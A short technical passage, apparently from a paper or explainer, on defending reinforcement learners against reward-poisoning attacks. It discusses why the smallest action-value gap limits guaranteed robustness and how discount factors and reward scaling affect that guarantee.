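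Potential-based shaping can't widen the gap, so the designer has to change the task's rewards in some other way. That requires some idea of which actions are best, and designers often use reinforcement learning because they don't know. Multiplying every reward by the same number doesn't require this knowledge, but it increases the genuine rewards in the same proportion, so the attack is no larger relative to them.

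The smallest gap can also be a poor measure of how vulnerable a learner is. If two actions are almost equally good in one state, the guaranteed cap is close to zero, even though choosing the wrong one there would hardly matter. The cap also shrinks as the learner gives more weight to future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the gap in the original two-state example is still 1, but the guaranteed cap falls from 0.05 to 0.005. A fixed attack would still need a cap above 0.5, so the guarantee is weaker but the learner is no more vulnerable. The linear environments that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues classify as robust are protected in a different way, by features that actions share.

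The worst-case defence would also be more useful if the best policy beat its neighbours by a wide margin under the clean rewards. The learner could then set a higher limit without treating genuine rewards as suspect, and an attacker who wanted to exceed that limit would have to make a larger change.
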